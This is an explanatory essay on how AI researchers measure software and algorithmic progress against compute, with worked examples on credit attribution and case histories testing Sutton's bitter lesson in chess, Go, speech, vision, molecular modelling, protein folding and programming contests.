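Compute is measured in FLOP and data in tokens, but algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers measure a better algorithm by the compute it saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. According to OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, better methods reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, by a factor of 44 in about seven years. Moore's Law would have cut the cost of a fixed computation only 11-fold over the same period. For text, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

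Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software in use. If a developer has 1e25 FLOP and software with a gain of 10 over some older software, its effective compute is 1e26 FLOP. The resulting model should perform about as well as one trained with the older software and ten times the compute. Effective compute is only meaningful relative to specific older software, because a different baseline would give a different gain.

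In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains the idea with a graph of capability against compute, on which each step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute. Better software shifts the curve to the left, so reaching any given level of capability takes less compute. If the new curve runs parallel to the old one, the gain is the same at every scale and a single number describes it. The improvement is scale-dependent if the new curve is also steeper, because the gain then grows with compute.

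*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). When f(C) is 10, the new algorithm needs a tenth of the compute. The paper reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design for text, widened as compute grew.

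The measure fails if no amount of compute would have let the old algorithm reach the new performance, because the gain would then be infinite. Distillation, which means training a model (usually a small one) on a stronger model's outputs, causes a different problem. Ho points out that it lets developers reach an existing level of capability with much less compute, but doesn't let them go beyond what the strongest models can already do. Multiplying a developer's compute by the gain from distillation would therefore overstate how capable its next leading model could be.

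### Software progress as a residual

Researchers can measure the gain from one algorithm by experiment. They can't do this for every change made over several years, because companies keep many of the changes secret. So they usually estimate the total gain by subtraction.

The method comes from economics. In 1957 Robert Solow calculated how much of the growth in American output came from additional capital and labour, and attributed the rest, now called the Solow residual, to technical change. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers typically estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain.

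Suppose that, with software held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Over some period, compute grows tenfold and the best score rises by 20 points. With the old software, that rise would have required 100 times the compute, so the remaining factor of ten is the estimate of software progress.

Any error in the other numbers changes this estimate. If compute actually grew only fivefold, software progress was 20-fold. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 20 points, compute explains the whole rise and there was no software progress. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used, so such errors are easy to make.

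Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the method to METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Their formula, with every growth rate on a logarithmic scale, amounts to this:

software growth = (horizon growth ÷ elasticity of horizon to compute) − compute growth

The division converts growth in the time horizon into growth in effective compute, and the subtraction removes the part that came from actual compute. This gives an estimate for software progress of about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the data show little more than that software improved.

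A residual also includes every cause nobody measured separately. Ho thinks better data may account for most of it, which is why he prefers the term "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress". Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate for a purpose, which teaches a model more per token. If they tune models for particular benchmarks, the higher scores count as software progress too, even if the models are no more useful.

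Distillation also inflates the residual. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, and took only 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, and the apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

Differences between companies can produce even stranger results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho doubts that the comparison reflects real progress. OpenAI may have had better software than xAI for some time, or the compute estimates may be wrong.

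The residual can also include improvements in people. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studied how much faster people completed consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. On a logarithmic scale, the total gain was 0.083, of which training compute explained 0.048. The paper labels the other 0.035 algorithmic progress, but acknowledges that it includes users' learning. If people had only become better at using the models, the resulting gain would still have been attributed to algorithms.

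Ho and others tried a more direct check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. This avoids assuming how much a tenfold increase in compute improves capability. But it doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms and better data, and their models covered too small a range of compute to show whether the gains depended on scale.

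### Why credit depends on the order

Even with perfect measurements, dividing the credit can be impossible. Suppose that compute grows 1,000-fold, from C0 to 1,000 × C0, and that developers switch to a new algorithm at some point along the way. The algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is

(C / C0)^0.2

where C is the compute that a developer uses with it. At the start the gain is 1, so the new algorithm is no better than the old one. At the end it is 1,000^0.2, or about 4. Effective compute has then grown about 4,000-fold, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

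Developers begin and end with the same models whether they adopt the algorithm at the start or at the end, but the timing changes how much credit the algorithm gets. If they adopt it at the start, nothing improves at that moment. The full gain of 3.6 orders of magnitude comes while compute is growing, so the algorithm gets no credit. If they adopt it at the end, compute has already supplied 3 orders of magnitude, and the switch adds the other 0.6.

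| Order | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first, then compute | 0 | 3.6 |
| Compute first, then algorithm | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two (Shapley) | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The last row is a Shapley decomposition, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs (six orders for three inputs). The shares always add up to the total gain, and the method treats all inputs alike. The 0.6 exists only because developers had both the new algorithm and the extra compute. The Shapley decomposition is one convention for splitting that joint gain fairly, but a different one could be just as reasonable.

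The Shapley share also doesn't measure how much of the gain would have been lost without an input. If compute had never grown, the new algorithm would not have helped, and the whole gain of 3.6 orders of magnitude would have disappeared. Without the algorithm, the gain would have been 0.6 orders of magnitude smaller. These losses add up to 4.2, more than the total gain, so they can't be shares of it. But a government deciding whether to restrict chips needs to know the loss from missing compute, which compute's Shapley share slightly understates in this example.

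The difference can be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold doesn't change this, because there is too little compute to make use of them. Raising compute tenfold instead gives 100,000, and doing both gives 1,000,000. Measured in orders of magnitude, the algorithms' share of this total gain is zero if they are improved first and half if they are improved second.

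Scale-dependence also distorts estimates of how fast software is improving. Suppose the developers in the earlier example keep the new algorithm and increase their compute another tenfold. The new algorithm's gain over the old one grows by a further factor of 1.6, although nobody has invented anything. This increase would count as software progress if the old algorithm were the reference, but not if the new one were. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress in language models may have come from growing compute in this way, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

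That wouldn't necessarily mean algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply of compute, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that help at the scale they already had. We can't tell from past data how well that search would have gone, because compute never stopped growing.

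Inputs that multiply each other therefore have no single correct shares of the credit. When an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale, measuring progress in orders of magnitude gives the same shares whichever input is counted first, but measuring it in raw units, as with the loaves, does not. When the gain depends on scale, the shares depend on which input is counted first even in orders of magnitude. A claim such as "compute caused 60% of AI progress" is meaningful only if it states how the credit was divided.

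### The bitter lesson as a difference in slope

Sutton argues, in effect, that built-in knowledge raises the curve of performance against compute, while a general method makes it steeper.

As an invented example, suppose a system with built-in knowledge scores 2 + 0.5 × log10(C) and a general method scores log10(C), where C is compute relative to its present amount. The general method starts 2 points behind, but each tenfold increase in compute raises its score by 1 point and the other system's by half a point.

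| Compute (C) | Score with built-in knowledge | Score of general method | Compute-equivalent gain of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 6 | 0.1 |

The two become equal once compute has grown 10,000-fold. If compute grows 5-fold a year, the recent rate for the largest training runs according to Bengio and colleagues, this takes about 6 years. If compute doubles every two years, roughly the rate OpenAI found for 1959 to 2012, it takes about 27 years. In that earlier period, expert knowledge could have stayed ahead for most of a researcher's career.

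The last column shows how many times as much compute the general method would need to match the system with built-in knowledge. The results follow the pattern Sutton described. At first the knowledge helps as much as a 100-fold increase in compute, but this advantage shrinks to nothing as scale grows. At the largest scale, the system with built-in knowledge needs ten times as much compute as the general method to reach the same score.

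If the rival had stayed at its original score of 2, the general method would have caught up after a 100-fold increase in compute. Because the rival improves too, catching up takes twice as long.

It also depends heavily on the difference in slope. If the system with built-in knowledge gained 0.8 points from each tenfold increase, as a good hybrid might, compute would have to grow ten-billion-fold before the general method caught up. That would take about 14 years at the recent rate and 66 at the older one. The general method would never catch up if the slopes were equal, and it might never catch up if it ran short of data and its curve flattened early.

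## Case histories: chess, Go, speech and vision

If Sutton is right, general methods should start out behind methods built on human knowledge and overtake them as computation grows. His essay covers four fields in a few sentences each. General methods won in all four, but some of the winning systems contained more human knowledge than his account suggests.

### Chess

A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and uses a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate who is winning in each position it reaches (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Looking further ahead takes much more computation because the possibilities multiply. If each side always had ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead would take 10,000 evaluations, and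 looking six turns ahead would take a million.

Early chess programs tried to imitate the way people think about the game. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a program called Chess 4.5 first showed in the late 1970s that speed might be a better approach. Machines built specially for chess then became dominant. In 1988 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searching about 700,000 positions a second.

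The last step to beating the world champion fits Sutton's story less well. In 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second but lost to Kasparov 4–2. The match was even after four games, and then Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, he designed a new chip with chess knowledge as the first priority and speed as the second.

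Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the team thought its search was already good enough. They spent the vast majority of their time between the two matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, most of them created and tuned by hand. One set of features scored each rook by what blocked it, and gave partial credit if the blocker was a friendly pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn. This detail was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and the machine could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

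Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5–2.5. Because the team had also more than doubled the number of chips, to 480, we can't tell from the result how much the added knowledge helped. Elo ratings, which measure the strength of players and programs, give a rough idea of how much speed helps. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The Deep Blue team had estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. By that estimate, doubling the speed would add about 60 points, enough to raise the expected score between evenly matched players from 50% to about 59%. Six games are far too few to detect such a difference.

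Deep Blue was also an early sign that learning could improve on expert judgement. The team used an automated tool to check the weights it had set by hand for pawns that shelter the king, and found them systematically too low. The team raised these weights before the rematch, and Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that this improved Deep Blue's play.

The best chess programs kept using hand-made evaluation for more than two decades after that. Until 2020, Stockfish, a free program developed by many volunteers, used an evaluation function written by experts. That year its developers introduced a small neural network trained on millions of positions that a search had already scored. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* notes that the new version examined only about half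 as many positions per second, so the better evaluation more than made up for the much slower search.

This supports Sutton, since a learned function replaced the largest piece of expert knowledge in the program. But the years just before the change fit his argument less well, because for a while a system with built-in knowledge caught up with a general method that had already passed it. In 2017 AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, beat Stockfish in a match. By October 2019 Stockfish had regained its title in a leading computer championship, according to the announcement of Stockfish 11. It still used its hand-made evaluation, and it beat a version of Leela, a neural-network program.

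The version that eventually won was a hybrid. Its network exploits the fact that a typical move in a board game changes very little, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation. The older Stockfish probably supplied the scores that the network learned from, and if so, some of the experts' knowledge also passed into the network.

### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. After each player has made one move, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best humans at Go, but a computer did so 19 years later.

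According to Sutton, researchers at first put enormous effort into using human knowledge of Go so that their programs would need less search. The first big advance came in 2006 with a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. A program using it judges a move by playing many fast, partly random games from the resulting position to the end, then concentrates on the moves that have won most often. Nobody has to write a formula for judging positions, and more computation allows more of these games. Thompson and colleagues report that the method soon brought a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a smaller board. Two years later, the developers of one such program, MoGo, were running it on supercomputers.

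DeepMind combined this kind of search with neural networks, then removed human input in stages:

| Program | Human input that remained | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Rules, expert games, hand-designed descriptions of the board | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, the board's symmetries | Beat the version that had played Lee by 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Learned chess and shogi as well as Go |

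AlphaGo started by learning from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and took only the positions of the stones as input. AlphaZero no longer used the equivalence of a Go position to its rotations and reflections, which doesn't hold in chess. All three still used networks suited to a grid, so some human choices remained.

Go is probably Sutton's best example, because the programs improved as people put less knowledge into them. But DeepMind also changed the network design between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo doesn't measure how much it helped to stop training on human games.

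Progress also required better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. But Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, guess that an earlier DeepMind method for learning video games could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to reach AlphaGo's level. They also calculate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with about an eighth of the training compute. These algorithmic improvements all made search or learning work better, as Sutton would expect.

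### Speech recognition

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton writes that some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract, while others were statistical systems based on hidden Markov models. The statistical systems did much more computation and eventually won.

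A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of states that we can't observe directly, such as the successive parts of a phoneme. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state, and a probability of producing each kind of sound. Developers estimate these probabilities from recordings. Given a new recording, the system looks for the words that maximise

P(sound | words) × P(words)

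The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so only the second term distinguishes them. "Two" is far more probable after "bus number". A system can learn this from examples of ordinary language without any rule about buses.

The DARPA programme's most successful system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, relied on both search and human knowledge. It recognised sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words by searching efficiently through a large network of possible sentences, which its developers had built from a grammar and pronunciations that people wrote. Later statistical systems also usually relied on hand-made pronunciation dictionaries. Deep learning then reduced the need for such knowledge, using still more computation and huge training sets.

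The overall trend fits Sutton's argument, but of his four cases, speech provides the least evidence about computation in particular. Collections of recordings grew during the same decades as computing power, and he gives no figures that separate their effects. People also had to transcribe many of those recordings, so part of the human work moved from writing rules to preparing data.

### Computer vision

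Early computer vision researchers chose which features their programs would detect. Sutton mentions edges, generalised cylinders and SIFT features, which describe small patches of an image in a way that changes little when the image is rotated or resized. A typical system measured such features and learned which combinations went with which label.

AlexNet, a neural network, ended this approach's lead in 2012. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs labeled photographs and were judged mainly on how often their five best guesses missed the correct label. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, according to *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020). The runner-up, which used established vision techniques, had an error about 10 percentage points higher. AlexNet trained on 1.28 million images with about 4.7e17 FLOP, which would take about 20 minutes on a chip that sustains 4e14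 operations a second.

Progress came from better methods as well as from more computation and data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques. He cut its error rate by more than half with no additional data or compute. Researchers in 1989 could therefore have done much better on the computers they had if they had known these techniques.

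AlexNet was a convolutional network. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the structure that convolution builds in. It cuts an image into square patches, treats them much as a language model treats tokens, and has to learn how they relate to one another. The researchers found it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but matched or beat them after training on as many as 300 million images. Karpathy likewise found that a tiny vision transformer performed poorly with only the compute of the 1989 network.

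Convolution is a clear example of built-in structure that helps at small scale and loses its advantage at large scale. In 2019 Sutton presented it as part of the approach that had won, but a year later a design with less built-in structure was ahead. Both designs still depended on images that people had chosen and, in most cases, on labels that people or their software had supplied.

### Measuring what computation contributed

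Thompson and colleagues collected data on computing power and performance in five fields. In each field they fitted a straight line that relates performance to the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
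| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The figures for protein folding and oil need the most caution. The team reviewed about 200 papers but found usable data for only five protein systems. For oil, the team could use data from only one of the four companies they had planned to study, BP. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, so a gain of 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase would add up to more than 200 points. A total that large is possible only because the estimate also assumes that finding oil with the same computing power became 14 points harder every year.

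A more general problem is that "variation explained" doesn't measure how much of the improvement computing power caused. Chess programs gained about 38 Elo points a year while their computing power grew 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. Suppose that ten times more computing power, with the same software, added only 150 points. Computing power would then have supplied 21 points a year and better software the other 17. Because both improved steadily together, a chart of ratings against computing power would look almost the same, and computing power would still seem to explain nearly all the improvement. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the algorithmic changes needed to use more computation, but point out that engineers have also tested the effect directly, for example by letting a weather model run for longer. Such tests show that more computation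 helps, but they don't show that it produced 88% of the gain in chess.

Running old and new software on the same machine separates the contributions of hardware and software much better. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski, who compared chess programs at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware had contributed roughly twice as much as software, which would be about two thirds of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues mention another study, which found that a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on a single desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level in 1997.

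This comparison still understates the role of computation, because developers also use a lot of it to improve their software. One test of Stockfish's new network took 60,000 games. A 1994 team with the same desktop processor could not have played enough games to find and check thousands of small improvements.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a wider range of problems, including chess, Go, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. Hernandez and Brown summarise it as finding that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For the two games, Grace estimated how much each doubling of hardware improved play and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Her software estimates for games are therefore residuals, so any error in her hardware estimates carries over to them.

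In vision, OpenAI's figure of a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet comes from Hernandez and Brown's study. They trained later networks, mostly with public code, and calculated how much compute each had used by the time it reached AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass.

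The figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It took 90 passes through the data, but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The method also can't measure AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems, because those systems never reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown think this unmeasured improvement was probably larger than the one they measured.

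They attribute the gains to techniques such as batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range, and connections that let information skip layers. Another gain came from using computation to search for a good network design. None of these techniques contains knowledge about what cats or cars look like. So although algorithms contributed a great deal to progress in vision, most were general methods of the kind Sutton favours.

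Erdil and Besiroglu took a statistical approach, using published results for 124 vision models. They fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and the year of publication, then used Shapley values to divide the credit:

| Period of progress | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (a 2015 convolutional network) | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
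| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, compared with every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the slower rate. The estimate also depends heavily on the chosen accuracy. They calculate a halving time of 7.7 months for models that label 60% of images correctly on the first guess, and less than one month for 88%. The halving time is so short at 88% because early designs would need enormous amounts of compute to reach that accuracy.

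### Cases that people don't retell

All four of Sutton's examples are famous successes. They show the same pattern in several quite different fields, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to chess. But we can't infer from them how often the pattern occurs, because he chose them after he knew how they had ended. Grace suggested treating her own estimates as optimistic for a similar reason, since problems that improve quickly attract attention and are often easier to measure. A broader survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson covered 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It found that algorithms had improved little or not at all for about half of the kinds of problem it examined.

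Weather forecasting is a success that fits the lesson badly. US forecasters increased their computing power almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, and the error of their three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Their programs used this computation to solve physicists' equations for the movement of air and heat on an increasingly fine grid, rather than to search or to learn from examples. So built-in knowledge can scale very well when it is accurate, although forecasting systems that learn from past weather have recently become serious competitors.

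We also can't see what the losing approaches would have achieved with continued work. Most vision researchers switched to neural networks after AlexNet, so nobody knows how good hand-made features might have become with another ten years of effort and much faster computers. Chess is a rare exception, because Stockfish's volunteers kept improving its hand-made evaluation after AlphaZero beat the program. They regained the lead within about two years, then got a larger improvement by replacing the hand-made evaluation with a neural network.

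## Head-to-head tests of built-in knowledge against general learning

A test at one compute budget can show only whether built-in knowledge helps at that scale, so the most useful tests compare systems at several budgets. Few tests do this, and some compare systems that also differ in training data or age.

### Go-specific knowledge

AlphaZero needed a huge amount of compute to learn Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that a program could learn with far less. Wu's program, KataGo, also starts from random play and uses no human games. After 19 days on about 27 chips, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 chips of the same type for about two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo used about a fiftieth as much compute as ELF OpenGo.

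He then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time and measured how much more training the program needed without each one:

| Improvement | Kind | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Go-specific | 1.65-fold |
| Extra facts about the position, and shortcuts at the end of a game | Go-specific | 1.55-fold |
| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | General | 1.60-fold |
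| Searching deeply on only some of the moves | General | 1.37-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30-fold |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discarding the bad ones | General | 1.25-fold |

If these gains multiply, the Go-specific changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.6 and the general ones by a factor of 3.6. Together they account for a factor of about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks differences in engineering explain some of the rest. He also suspects that his test runs, which lasted only about two days, understated the benefit of techniques that were still becoming more useful.

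KataGo's Go-specific changes contain no advice about good moves. Some give the network facts that follow from the rules, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones. Others change what the network has to predict. AlphaZero learns only who won each game, so a loss gives it little information about which part of the board it misjudged. KataGo also predicts who will own each point, so it gets a separate correction for every part of the board.

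KataGo still scaled with this knowledge built in. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo, which still used hand-engineered features, as the strongest publicly available Go program of the time. Its newest networks had by then trained for over 15,000 chip-days, about 30 times as many as the original. But Wu measured the features' value only in his two-day runs, so we can't tell whether they still saved compute at the larger scale.

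### Symmetries of physical space

If you rotate a whole scene, the forces and movements in it rotate too. An equivariant network has this fact built in. For any rotation g and any input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

so rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way, whatever values the parameters take. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Developers can help it through data augmentation, which in this case means training on randomly rotated copies of the examples.

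Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one of similar design. Both had to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. With practically unlimited data and budgets from 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP, the lowest loss for a compute budget C followed these formulas:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

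The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. According to the first formula, an ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the advantage slowly shrinks and disappears at around 1e27 FLOP. But the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap, so the results are also consistent with an advantage that never shrinks.

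The 13-fold gain is measured in arithmetic operations and may be much smaller in practice, because the equivariant transformer used its chips less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time. When data was scarce, the equivariant transformer led by much more, but data augmentation closed that gap if the ordinary transformer went through its examples thousands of times.

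Built-in symmetry helped even more in a study of the forces between atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on a dataset of 34 million molecular structures. With C as training compute, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.142 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry, and to C^−0.403 for the one with the most detailed symmetric representation. Ten times more compute therefore reduced the loss by 28% for the first network and 60% for the second. The gap also widened when they measured training in hours on identical chips instead of in FLOP.

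Here the built-in knowledge made the curve steeper, the reverse of the pattern Sutton expects. The four networks also differ in other ways, but symmetry probably explains part of the difference in steepness. Allowing more detailed geometric features in the best design made its curve steeper still, but training an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not steepen its curve.

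A general method did better on a similar task. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary transformer only basic information about each molecule, such as the type and position of its atoms. The billion-parameter model predicted energies and forces about as accurately as a physics-based network trained with the same compute and data. It also learned some physics. In its early layers, one atom's influence on another fell roughly with the square of the distance between them, as electrostatic forces do.

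Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they were unstable to train, so the general method they compared with the symmetric networks may have been a weak one. Kreiman and colleagues got a transformer to work by training it in two stages. But equal accuracy at one compute budget doesn't show which network would gain more from further compute, and for molecules that remains an open question.

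Built-in symmetry can also help with problems outside the range of the training data. In *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026), a model that infers logical rules stayed reliable on problems 85 times larger than any it was trained on, while the accuracy of a version without the symmetries fell towards chance. The test used small synthetic problems and increased their size without making the rules more complex.

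For photographs, built-in structure seems to matter less. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how consistently image-recognition networks respond when a picture shifts slightly. Vision transformers were as consistent as convolutional networks of the same accuracy, although convolution is meant to build in this consistency. More data, larger models and better training improved consistency more than changing the design did.

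### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts this shape from the sequence, and its design includes a lot of biological and geometric knowledge. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because positions that change together during evolution are often near each other in the folded protein. It also keeps a separate representation of every pair of amino acids and updates these representations in triangles, because the distances among any three points constrain one another.

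Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, replaced all of this with standard transformer blocks. Their model starts from random atomic positions and gradually moves them into a folded shape, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. It learns about rotation through data augmentation. Wang and colleagues tested it on two sets of proteins, CAMEO22 and the harder CASP14. The TM-score measures how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match:

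| System | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold2 on the easier test set but is far behind on the harder one, even though Wang and colleagues used a larger model and more training data than earlier folding systems had. The comparison with ESMFold is more encouraging for general methods, because the two perform about equally well overall although only ESMFold keeps a representation of pairs of amino acids. Both systems use a language model trained on protein sequences instead of searching for related sequences. Much of AlphaFold2's lead may therefore come from the evolutionary information it looks up for each protein, rather than from the design of its network.

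SimpleFold also depends heavily on the specialised systems it is meant to replace. Its largest version was trained on about 8.7 million structures. Only around 160,000 of these came from laboratory experiments, and earlier programs, including AlphaFold2, predicted the rest. This is a form of distillation, so some of AlphaFold2's built-in knowledge probably reached SimpleFold through the data. The results show that a general network can absorb much of what a specialised one has learned, but not that it could have learned the same from the experimental structures alone.

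Specialised designs have also become simpler. Brehmer and colleagues note that AlphaFold3 replaced AlphaFold2's built-in rotational symmetry with data augmentation, though Wang and colleagues point out that it kept the pair representations and triangle updates.

### Strategies for programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two ways of using a language model in this contest.

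OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving its o1 model further reinforcement learning on programming and adding a hand-designed strategy. The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs. It ranked the groups with a formula that engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted the most promising programs. The later o3 model had no such strategy. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute.

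| System | Rating on CodeForces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The strategy added 407 rating points on CodeForces and 57 points at the IOI. Most of the CodeForces gain came from simply rejecting any program that failed the problem's public tests. When neither model used a strategy, o3 scored 917 rating points higher than o1-ioi on CodeForces and 240 points higher at the IOI. The gain from the stronger model was therefore more than twice the gain from the strategy on CodeForces and about four times the gain at the IOI.

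Almost all of o3's lead therefore comes from its being a stronger model, which OpenAI had trained with much more compute. But part of that strength was a learned version of the same idea. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one. OpenAI concludes that the hand-made strategy was no longer needed, but the results show only that o3 could beat the older system without it. OpenAI doesn't report testing o3 with the full strategy, which might have raised its score further. The o3 version tested on the IOI problems had also been trained on more recent data.

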